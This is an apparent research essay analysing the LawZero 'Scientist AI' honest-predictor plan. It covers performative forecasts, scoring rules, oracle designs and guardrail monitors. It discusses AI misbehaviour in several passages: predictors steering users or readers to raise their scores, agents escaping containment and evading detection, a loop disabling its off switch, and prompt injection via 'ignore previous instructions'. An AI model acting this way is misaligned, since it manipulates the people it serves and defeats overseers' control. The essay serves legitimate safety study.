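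There is some evidence that language models' faults can have common causes. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and others, which found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on a broad range of others. LawZero's predictor would learn differently, so the study doesn't establish that it would have the same problem, but the finding does make it a poor default to assume that its faults would be independent.

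### The replies

Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that it doesn't matter whether the errors come from a hidden goal, from ordinary approximation or from a posterior that explains the data through a scheming agent. In each case the predictor needs a structured pattern of errors, and they expect such patterns to be rare in every band. Their argument is consistent with the theorem, since R_shell already includes predictors with a common mechanism. But it gives no reason to think the fraction is closer to 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ than to 10⁻⁶.

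They also require that questions about harm carry substantial weight in training, so that a predictor with many errors on them would score worse and fall into a different band. This helps more against broad biases than narrow ones. If questions about harm have 1% of the weight and a mechanism affects one in 10,000 of them, it affects a millionth of the total weight and hardly changes the score.

An appendix replaces the two terms with a more detailed bound based on geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for roughly every question people could ask. In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely. If 10,000 out of a million dimensions matter for some harm, they account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for 2% or more is less than 1 in 10⁸⁴⁹.

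This result depends on how many independent ways the errors can vary. A network uses the same parameters to answer many questions, so changing one parameter may change thousands of answers at once. If the errors varied in only 1,000 independent ways, 10 of which mattered for the harm, the same formula would give a bound of 14%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training score. A shared mechanism behind the errors would be such a change.

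They also offer a result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who doubt that it is small. As the predictor approaches the posterior, using it behind the guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior there. This result requires the predictor to converge on the questions people actually ask, and it separately assumes that the posterior's answers are safe when taken together. It gives no guarantee for a predictor whose training stops early, which is the case the theorem was meant to cover.

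### How to test the claim

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could refute their claim. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them into narrow bands by score, and search each band for dangerous ones, especially the bands where trained predictors cluster. If they found many in one band, R_shell couldn't be as small as the argument requires. Researchers could also check whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients, predicts which members of a band are dangerous. If so, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones by accident, and C_bad might be large.

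Finding no dangerous predictors would be much less informative than finding one. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million training runs that produced none. They would also have to recognize a dangerous predictor, which current lie detectors can't reliably do.

A cheaper experiment would test directly whether the errors are independent. Researchers could train thousands of small predictors, choose those with similar scores, and count how many underestimate the harm in two, four or eight related cases at once. Suppose 10% of them get any given case wrong. The table compares independent errors with a population in which one predictor in 100 has a mechanism that makes it get every case wrong.

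| Cases a predictor gets wrong together | If errors are independent | If 1 in 100 has a common mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.0% |

With 10,000 predictors, about one would get all four cases wrong if the errors were independent, and about 100 would if some had the common mechanism. If the fraction that got every case wrong kept falling as researchers added cases, LawZero's argument would be much stronger. If it leveled off, the level would be a rough estimate of how common such mechanisms are, though the experiment would probably miss a mechanism present in fewer than about one in 10,000 predictors. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger predictors, because a more capable network may be more likely to apply one mechanism to many questions.

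## Honest forecasts that change what they forecast

An honest predictor reports what it believes, but releasing a prediction can change the chance of what it predicts. This is usually called *performative prediction*, and it means that what the predictor should believe can depend on what it reports. If a newspaper puts the chance of a bank run at 90%, frightened depositors withdraw their money and make a run more likely, whereas if it puts the chance at 10%, most of them leave their money where it is. Forecasts of inflation, crime, epidemics and share prices can have similar effects.

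The usual standard of honesty in such cases is a *self-consistent* forecast, one that is still right after its release. If *f*(*q*) is the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced *q*, the self-consistent forecasts are the solutions of

*f*(*q*) = *q*

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, adopt this standard because people can safely base decisions on a forecast that meets it. If *f*(*q*) is far from *q*, people can conclude very little from the forecast.

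### Several right answers, or none

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a bank run depends on a newspaper's forecast as follows:

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5 (*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9)

The last term is zero when *q* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these three forecasts is right if the newspaper prints it. Any other forecast is wrong. Printing 30%, for example, leads to a chance of about 25%. An honest newspaper still has to choose among the three numbers, and the bank's survival may depend on which one it prints.

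Sometimes no forecast is right. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a government that orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain, so the outbreak never happens if the forecast is above 50% and always happens if it is 50% or lower.

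This can happen only because the government's response jumps at 50%. If *f* is continuous, there is always at least one self-consistent forecast, and if the absolute value of its slope also stays below 1, there is exactly one. But many real decisions have thresholds. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, so the actual risk is 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, so the actual risk is 90%. If developers kept retraining the predictor on the results, its forecasts would swing back and forth across the threshold.

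A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected squared error. These patients then just miss the extra care and 90% of them die, so the expected error is 0.13, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 90%. The most accurate predictor the hospital could train would therefore cause the most deaths.

### Why the honest forecast can score worst

Even when exactly one forecast is self-consistent, a proper scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.2 + 0.6*q* when the forecaster announces *q*. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, the solution to *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

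As Boeken and colleagues explain, the expected squared error has two parts. If the event's real chance is *p*, they are

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the forecaster's error about the chance. The second is the error that remains even if she gets the chance exactly right, and it is largest when *p* is 0.5.

| Forecast announced | Resulting chance | Error about the chance | Remaining error | Total |
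|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast scores worst. If the forecaster announces 0 or 1, she gets the chance wrong by 20 percentage points, but she also makes the event easier to predict, which helps her score more than the error hurts it. The log score doesn't solve the problem. It penalizes false certainty without limit, so 0 and 1 are no longer the best forecasts, but the best ones are then about 17% and 83%, when the real chances are about 30% and 70%.

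Whether an AI predictor would learn to do this depends on how developers train it. If training tries out different announcements and reinforces those that score well, the predictor will move toward 0 or 1. If each round of training instead treats past outcomes as fixed and fits the predictor to them, it will move toward 0.5. For instance, if the predictor announces 0.9, the event happens 74% of the time. After retraining, it announces 0.74, and the event happens 64% of the time. With further retraining, the rate falls to 59% and continues down toward 50%.

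Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this second kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods give the predictor no incentive to favor one such forecast over another, so the starting point determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, retraining from 50% leads to 10%, while retraining from 70% leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but nobody chose whether the bank would be sound or would probably face a run.

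Developers might get the first kind of training without intending to. Rubi Hudson points out that a model could learn to search for high-scoring answers by itself, or companies could keep whichever predictors are most accurate in use. Training on historical data doesn't determine whether a predictor will take its influence into account once people read its answers, because it had no influence on the events in the data. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Johannes Treutlein say they would like a predictor that ignores its own influence, but they think this is unlikely to happen by default and don't know how to train for it.

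### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases like the one in the table, where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. If *f* is a smooth function chosen at random in a reasonable way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, though a simple class of rules avoids this in a model that includes audits.

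For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. Their method raises the stakes exponentially with the forecast. For example, a rule of this type might pay

e^(30*q*) × (1/30 + *y* − *q*)

where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is an ordinary proper scoring rule when forecasts have no influence. In the example from the table, the best forecast under this rule is 0.55, and the resulting chance is 0.53, an error of only two percentage points.

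But the same small mistake now lowers the forecaster's score by about 26 billion times as much near 90% as near 10%. Replacing 30 with 60 would halve the error and square this ratio. An AI trained with such a rule might hardly learn to predict unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy penalizes the same mistake very unevenly across probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

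These rules also favor some self-consistent forecasts over others. In the bank example, the rule above gives its highest score to a forecast a little over 90%, so the forecaster would be nearly honest and would make a run probable.

Boeken and colleagues avoid both problems by removing the part of the score that rewards predictable events. They need several independent outcomes of the same situation to do this. If the event happens in a share *s* of *n* cases, the forecaster's penalty is

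(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

On average, this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the real chance. In the example from the table, announcing 0 brings an average penalty of 0.04 and announcing 0.5 brings none, so the forecaster now does better by being honest. The method works with as few as two cases, but a particular bank's week can't be repeated, so it provides only one. Every self-consistent forecast has an average penalty of zero, so if there are several, the forecaster can choose among them for any reason, including a bad one.

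### Hiding the answer or limiting it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) took a different approach for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. They assumed the worst case, in which some answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and the oracle would give that answer if doing so raised its reward.

Their *counterfactual oracle* is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and is shut down before people read its answer. It therefore can't earn a reward by influencing readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

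They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. One company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed its profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The trained oracle would therefore predict 6, and once people read this, the company would earn

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The self-consistent forecast is 10.5. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

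If the forecast stays hidden, there is usually only one right answer, so nobody has to choose among several. But the oracle's honest answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, and readers need to know what will happen once they have. The difference is largest when reading the forecast would most change the outcome. Developers must also ask many more questions than the oracle learns from, about 100 for each one if the machine hides 1% of answers. They must be able to check hidden answers automatically too, so to ask whether a treatment works, for instance, they have to commit to trying it whenever the answer is hidden.

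The safeguard can fail when people really want the answer, because they may ask again or consult another oracle if the first one hides it. Hudson and Treutlein describe two companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if its own answer were hidden but people read the other's. The only stable pairs of answers are self-consistent forecasts, so the oracles may influence prices together even though neither is rewarded for doing so.

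Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of permitted answers. People can leave out any answer that looks dangerous, and a list of 32 company names leaves little room for a manipulative message. But people read the answers and the oracle is scored on them, so it still has an incentive to steer the outcome. In the table's example, an oracle permitted to answer 0, 0.5 or 1 would still choose 0 or 1. The list limits the harm a dishonest answer can do, but it doesn't define or reward honesty.

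The limit is also easy to weaken by accident. Two oracles with 32 answers each can produce 1,024 combinations, and two answers that are harmless alone might be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise settling one oracle's reward before consulting the next. They also recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

Both designs rule out open-ended conversation. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for useful questions to ask such oracles, and in *Contest* he suggested an indirect way to choose among a million safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, people fund that team and another chosen at random, and the oracle gets a reward if the funders later judge that its team did better. This could help people choose projects, but it rewards the oracle for impressing the judges, which brings back the problem of feedback from people who may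 be wrong.

### A separate forecast for each choice

When a forecast affects the world through one person's decision, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each option. In the Covid-19 example, she can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are right whatever the government then does.

This works if the options account for every way the forecast could affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if this condition holds. The condition is hard to meet for a bank run, because the forecast affects the outcome through thousands of depositors, and a forecast of what happens if they all withdraw their money isn't much help.

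Conditional forecasts also create a new reason to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. Suppose a manager will fund whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager funds A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If she claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager funds B, her expected error falls to 0.19, and her false forecast for A is never tested.

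Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't remove this incentive in general. One solution is to pay the forecaster according to how much the manager benefits, but then somebody has to write down everything the manager cares about. For a powerful AI system, this would bring back much of the alignment problem.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete. Each predictor is rewarded with its ordinary score minus the average ordinary score of the others. If one of them steers the manager toward an easier prediction, the others' scores rise just as much, so the gain cancels out.

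In the example, the manager uses the more favorable of two forecasts for each project. If both predictors are honest, both score zero. If one predictor gives A a 20% chance, the manager still funds A because the other forecasts 50%, and the dishonest predictor loses by 0.09. If it instead gives B a 60% chance, the manager funds B, and it loses by about 0.12. Shared dishonesty isn't stable either, because if both give A a 20% chance, either one can gain 0.09 by switching to the honest forecast.

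Hudson proves that, with two or more predictors, the manager chooses the best option in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasts for the other options may be somewhat wrong, because the predictors have only a weak incentive to get them right. A manager willing to choose at random among several acceptable options can get honest forecasts for all of them. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that don't favor particular outcomes or actions, only zero-sum rules of this kind can work, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

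The options also have to be specific enough. If a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, the predictors can still influence what he orders. A detailed list could be very long, but Hudson shows that the user can search it by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

In Hudson's experiments, models made predictions for eight possible actions with eight possible outcomes, and a simulated user chose an action based on them. Training deliberately let the models raise their scores by influencing that choice. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the user's benefits stopped rising. With competition, accuracy and benefits both kept improving. Another experiment used models that had already learned to steer the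 user's choice. Making each model compete against a slightly different version of its own predictions removed the steering faster and more completely than retraining the model where steering had no effect.

These results come from a small artificial environment, and the theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. A predictor with private information might behave differently. Competition removes only the incentive that comes from the score. Two predictors can't both raise their scores by colluding, since the scores add up to zero, but they might collude if they shared some other goal.

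The same subtraction can help with a single public forecast, although Hudson's theorems don't cover that case. Suppose that, in the table's example, a newspaper publishes the average of two predictors' forecasts. If both predictors announce 0, the event's chance is 20% and they tie. If one moves to 0.1, the chance becomes 23%, and that predictor wins by 0.036. Each predictor gains by moving closer to 0.5 until both have reached it.

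### Setting the answer by hand

LawZero would have the predictor estimate *f* and let separate code decide what to announce. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an *intervention*, a term from the study of causation for setting a value instead of observing it. A well-informed forecaster's announcement of a 90% chance of a bank run is evidence that the bank was already in trouble, but an announcement set to 90% regardless of the facts is not, and can only affect what happens next. The predictor must therefore answer questions like "How likely is a run if the system's answer is set to 90%?", and setting the answer must not change the probabilities it assigns to past events.

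Each such question has a single Bayesian posterior, so LawZero's definition of honesty still works. It just doesn't determine which number to announce. For that, the surrounding code looks for an answer *q* that satisfies

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*))

where "do" marks something set by hand. This is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with the predictor's estimate in place of *f*. If there are several solutions, the code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. In the bank example, it would probably announce 10%. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the predictor itself from having a preference.

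LawZero thus gives the clearest answer to who chooses the forecast, namely the people who write and approve the code. But the code would announce 10% because that forecast makes a run less likely, and an honest predictor is not supposed to choose answers for their effects. The code can at least choose only among forecasts that will be right, and anyone with access to it can see why it chose the one it did. Agreeing on the criteria may be difficult, since a forecast that raises a share's price helps its owners and hurts buyers. Hudson and Treutlein point out that asking for the forecast that is better for humanity brings back the alignment problem that oracles were meant to avoid.

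If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can announce the one that comes closest. In the Covid-19 example, it would announce 50%, and an outbreak would then be certain, so it would be better to withhold the answer or give a separate forecast for each choice.

The plan also requires the predictor to estimate accurately how people will react to its answers, but it has no data on this before its first release. Suppose it underestimates its influence in the example from the table and models the chance as 0.2 + 0.4*q*. The announced forecast will then be 33%, but the real chance will be 40%. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases where predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The predictor could learn from these that its answers have effects, but probably not how frightened a bank's depositors will be.

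## Whether an honest predictor would be safe and useful

Bengio thinks most of the work of making AI safe would be done if LawZero built a predictor that closely matches the Bayesian posterior and has no preferences about the effects of its answers. In an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety."

He argues that an AI system can prevent a harmful action by predicting that the action will probably cause harm and then not taking it. Designers need accurate answers to questions like "How likely is this harm if the system does this?" and some simple code that blocks an action when the probability is too high. They don't need an AI system that cares about people. The system that proposes the actions can even have bad goals, as long as every action goes through this check.

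AI companies already use monitors of this sort, but Bengio thinks they are either too weak or untrustworthy. A small classifier may be less capable than the agent it monitors, so the agent could find a harmful action that the classifier fails to flag. A full-scale language model is more capable, but its training may have given it hidden goals too. Bengio compares such a monitor to a prison guard whom the inmates can corrupt. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he discusses recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. An honest predictor as capable as the agent would be a better monitor.

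### From predictor to agent

Customers mostly want AI systems that act, and a predictor only answers questions. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, writes in his summary that this was until recently the biggest practical objection to the plan. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into an agent and keep the safety guarantees. A program would query the predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then choose among the actions that are safe enough.

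For example, a hospital asks an agent to speed up a slow database, and the designers allow at most a 1% chance of losing patient records.

| Possible action | Chance of fixing the problem | Chance of losing records |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 30% | 0.1% |
| Reorganize the database overnight | 80% | 0.2% |
| Delete old files | 95% | 40% |

The program reorganizes the database. The predictor has no preference among the three actions, because the goal and the limit are both in the program.

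A search for good actions also finds the predictor's mistakes. A predictor that wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 will almost certainly block any single one, but if the program considers 10,000 harmful actions, about ten will pass, and the program will choose one of those if it looks best for the user's goal. Bengio concedes that a guardrail cannot stop an agent trained to defeat it, because no neural network is perfect.

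He proposes training both sides together, as one network that answers questions about both actions and harm. Training would avoid optimizing actions heavily where the harm estimates are uncertain, and the system would reject questions when its answer is too uncertain. This should help with mistakes that show up as uncertainty in the network's estimates. It would help less with confident mistakes, which the network may also make when choosing actions.

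The guarantee rests on the claim that training is extremely unlikely to produce an agent that achieves a harmful goal too difficult for a network with random settings to achieve. Bengio says the guarantee doesn't formally depend on the uncertainty estimates. That claim is close to the argument that dangerous predictors are rare, so the same doubt about errors with a common cause applies to it. LawZero does not appear to have published the mathematics for agents, and Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on their predictor to future work.

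### Honest answers that are dangerous plans

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, gives the example of someone asking how to cure cancer. One step in the honest answer might be to build a powerful AI agent to find the cure. Even if every statement in the answer were true, anyone who followed it would take the risk that LawZero wants to avoid.

LawZero's predictor outputs probabilities rather than plans, but this is only a partial defense, because a program could generate many plans and keep the one the predictor rates most likely to succeed. The guardrail is a better defense. It could withhold the cancer plan if its definition of harm covers what the new agent might do.

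Defenders of the approach also point out that a hostile agent chooses its outputs to bring about some result even when people try to prevent it. An honest predictor doesn't adjust its answers to overcome resistance, so people who distrust a plan can ask about its side effects and get an honest reply.

LawZero's definition of honesty covers the predictor's answer to a question and doesn't require it to volunteer anything else. The predictor can honestly answer yes to "Will this treatment shrink the tumor?" even if the treatment will also kill the patient, so users have to ask about other effects.

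### Defining harm

Somebody still has to decide which harms the guardrail checks for. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and don't try to answer it. They say a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect one is good enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

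That reply is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but an agent that searches for the best permitted action may find a harmful one that the definition of harm doesn't cover. If designers define harm as deaths within a year, the agent may choose an action that kills people after eighteen months. The predictor will correctly report that this action is unlikely to cause "harm" as defined, so making it more honest won't help.

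Bengio would describe harm in ordinary language, because he thinks nobody can write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society. The guardrail's caution about vague wording helps when one of the plausible readings is right, but not when the designers have clearly described the wrong thing.

Designers also have to decide how much added risk to accept. Meeting a stricter limit would provide more safety, but more predictors would exceed it and count as dangerous, so it would be harder to argue that dangerous predictors are rare.

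### Misuse

An honest predictor would also be useful to criminals and dictators. A poisoner could use it to learn that a recipe will fail and which changes would make it work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his guarantee covers only harm that an AI system does of its own accord, and the LawZero paper explicitly excludes misuse. Someone could remove the guardrail, or tell an agent to look after itself. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than people accidentally losing control of AI, because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control.

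His remedy for misuse is an agreement among countries to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats the predictor as one part of a wider safety architecture that complements checks on the whole system.

LawZero's design makes control of the surrounding code especially important, because the predictor would not itself refuse to help with a crime. The risk of misuse is no reason to prefer a dishonest system, though, since people can misuse any capable AI system.

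People without access to that code might still try to trick the system, for example by hiding the words "ignore previous instructions" in a document. Contextualization should make this harder, because the predictor would receive only a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect partial protection at best, since an attacker could also target the software that does the rewriting.

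### Small risks that add up

The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so it doesn't by itself keep a long series of answers safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

A strict budget would be hard to enforce. Suppose developers let the odds of harm double over 1,000 answers. Doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, so each answer may add at most about 0.0007. If the chance of harm is 1% without an answer, the guardrail has to allow an answer that raises it to 1.0005% and block one that raises it to 1.001%. A real predictor is unlikely to be that precise. The system could instead keep a running total and use more of the budget on valuable answers, but it would have to stop answering when the budget ran out.

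How well a guardrail works also depends on the information it receives. Suppose someone asks for a poison recipe one step at a time. If the guardrail receives the earlier answers, it can predict that the last step will complete the recipe. If the person splits the steps among ten accounts, or among ten companies' predictors, each step may look harmless. The LawZero paper's guarantee covers only a single predictor.

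Experiments with current models suggest that checking actions one by one is not enough. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the consequences of an agent's actions. In the strictest version, the agent had to revise any action the models predicted would be unsafe. The table compares agents under this rule with agents that had no forecasts.

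| Model | Safety score on computer tasks | Completion score on computer tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The rule made all four agents safer on computer tasks, though three completed less of their work. On household tasks, only one agent completed more tasks safely. Two of the four agents became less safe on computer tasks when they received the forecasts only as advice.

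These models were not trained to be honest predictors, and their forecasts got worse further into the future, so a better predictor might do better. But when Zhao and colleagues gave agents forecasts verified by trying the action in a sandbox, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. An honest predictor that judged only the next action could have the same problem. Some of the safety gains also persisted when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so the agents may sometimes have benefited from having to reconsider, whatever the forecast was.

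### A loop that acts

Critics of LawZero's plan say the difference between a predictor and an agent is too small to provide much safety. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays whichever move it rates highest. Similarly, a loop that queries a predictor and acts on the result is an agent, even if the predictor inside it isn't.

Bengio agrees, and says that even the guardrail is somewhat agentic because it makes decisions. He claims that goals should be in code that people can read rather than hidden in a network's weights. This is an advantage because people can inspect and change a written goal, but they can't tell from the goal alone which plans the loop will find.

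In his September essay, Bengio explains that staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal. This also applies to the loop. If disabling the off switch raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, an honest predictor will report that, and the program will disable the switch unless the guardrail treats doing so as harm. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of people's ability to inspect or shut down the system among the harms that designers could specify. Even with a disinterested predictor, the agent's safety then depends on that list and on accurate forecasts.

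### Science without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system that never acts will be a poor scientist. If patients who take a drug recover more often than others, the drug may work, or doctors may be giving it to healthier patients. A randomized trial can settle the question, but more records of the same kind can't without further assumptions. According to the post, laboratories whose AI systems explore the world are likely to stay ahead.

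A commenter replied that some of the necessary assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that such a system would only index what people already know. That answer underestimates the plan, because the training data can include results from randomized trials and other experiments, and the predictor could draw conclusions from them that nobody has written down. The objection is stronger for questions where nobody has done the right experiment.

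For those, Bengio would use the predictor to choose experiments by their *information gain*, the amount by which a result is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. In experiment A, a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other. In experiment B, the chances are 60% and 40%. After A, one theory has a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.53 bits. After B, the leading theory has a probability of only 60%, which leaves 0.97 bits, so the gain is 0.03 bits, about an eighteenth of the gain from A.

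People or a separate program would run the experiment after a check for harm, and the results would become data for a later predictor. This answers the claim that the predictor itself must act, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would learn as quickly as an agent trained through its own experience. A program that keeps choosing experiments is also an agent, with knowledge as its goal, so it needs the same precautions as any other loop.

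Bengio and colleagues would let the system use tools such as databases and simulations only to reduce error on the current question, and would never train the predictor to influence the world through them. Bengio's reason is that a system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions might try to make the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

### Whether an ordinary classifier would do

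Some forum critics doubt that a guardrail needs a Bayesian predictor. Developers can train an ordinary classifier on examples of harmful and harmless actions to output a probability of harm, and set the threshold for blocking an action as low as they like. Such classifiers are often well calibrated on cases like those in their training data, and continued training can keep them calibrated on average as cases change.

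The Bayesian design is meant to help with unfamiliar cases. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things we can't risk from a superintelligent AI. Suppose every dangerous recipe in the training data contains the word "toxin". The data then fit both the rule that a recipe is dangerous if it makes a poison and the rule that it is dangerous if it contains that word. An ordinary classifier may learn the second rule and give a poison recipe without the word a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the same as a cake recipe. No threshold can then block the poison recipe and allow the cake recipe. A predictor that assigned the two rules equal probability would give the poison recipe about a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the guardrail would block it.

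LawZero's predictor may have two other advantages. It is supposed to avoid repeating the mistakes in people's labels, and developers could change the definition of harm by rewording the question, without collecting new labels.

The critics reply that the posterior gives both rules substantial weight only if the prior does. If the prior favors the word "toxin" as strongly as ordinary training does, the Bayesian predictor will make the same mistake. If developers know of a better prior, they might be able to build a similar preference into ordinary training. Neither side has tested this. Researchers could train both kinds of guardrail with the same data and computing power, set their thresholds to block the same share of harmless actions, and compare how many unfamiliar harms they catch.

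### What evidence would decide the objections

Most of these objections are about relying on an honest predictor, and would still apply if it matched the posterior perfectly. Others are about the definition of honesty. The tumor example raises the question of whether an honest system should volunteer important facts, which people have to settle by deciding what they want from it. They could then test whether a predictor that only answers questions leaves users with false beliefs. If "harm" is so vague that a claim about it is neither definitely true nor definitely false, the definition doesn't determine an honest answer. Researchers could check for this by seeing whether people who agree on all the facts of a case still disagree about whether it is harmful.

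Researchers could study reliance separately by building a simulated world in which they can calculate the exact probability of every outcome. They would give an agent these probabilities and see what harm it still caused. Any remaining harm would come from the definition of harm, the accepted level of risk or the way the loop uses the probabilities. Researchers could then replace the exact probabilities with a trained predictor's estimates and attribute any additional harm to the predictor's errors.

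| Objection | Test |
|---|---|
| Honest answers can be dangerous plans | Offer plans with serious side effects and count how many the guardrail releases |
| Designers may define harm badly | Let the agent search more actions and see whether harms outside the definition increase |
| Small risks add up | Compare the total harm over thousands of answers with the risk budget |
| The loop may seek control | Leave the off switch out of the definition of harm and see whether the agent disables it |
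| Science requires acting | Compare discoveries per experiment with those of an agent trained through its own experience |

Misuse is harder to test this way because researchers can measure how easily outsiders trick the guardrail, but they can't test who will control the code around it.

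## How much priority the problem deserves

Building an honest predictor and running those tests would take people and money that could go to other alignment research. Hardly anyone in the field thinks honesty is unimportant, but researchers disagree about whether to work on it directly and on a large scale or to expect it to result from other work.

### A result that more than one agenda needs

The reply to *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* ends by urging researchers to give the question higher priority. Christiano's plan at the time relied on predicting what people would say, and malign hypotheses threatened both that plan and MIRI's work on agent foundations. He expected the same theoretical tools to help with both.

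A result that two agendas need is more likely to matter than a result that only one needs. If each agenda independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19% (1 − 0.9²). Christiano added the qualifications that people need this kind of argument only if they want a theoretically convincing case, and that it might be possible for one agenda and impossible for the other.

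Both agendas have changed since then. ARC now hopes that its explanations of networks will show which predictors are honest, which would make honesty a result of its program rather than a prerequisite. MIRI has shifted its main effort away from technical research. The original version of Christiano's argument is therefore much weaker now.

UK AISI, the British institute behind the debate agenda, notes that honesty is roughly the target of debate, ARC's work and Scientist AI alike. These agendas may still need different results, since a theorem about debate wouldn't help LawZero construct Scientist AI's training objective. But they all face the question of which model training will produce when several would score equally well. LawZero needs the dangerous ones to be rare, and debate needs models that don't hold back their best arguments. This shared question is a good reason to study how training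 selects among models, but it doesn't favor any particular definition of honesty.

### Importance and tractability

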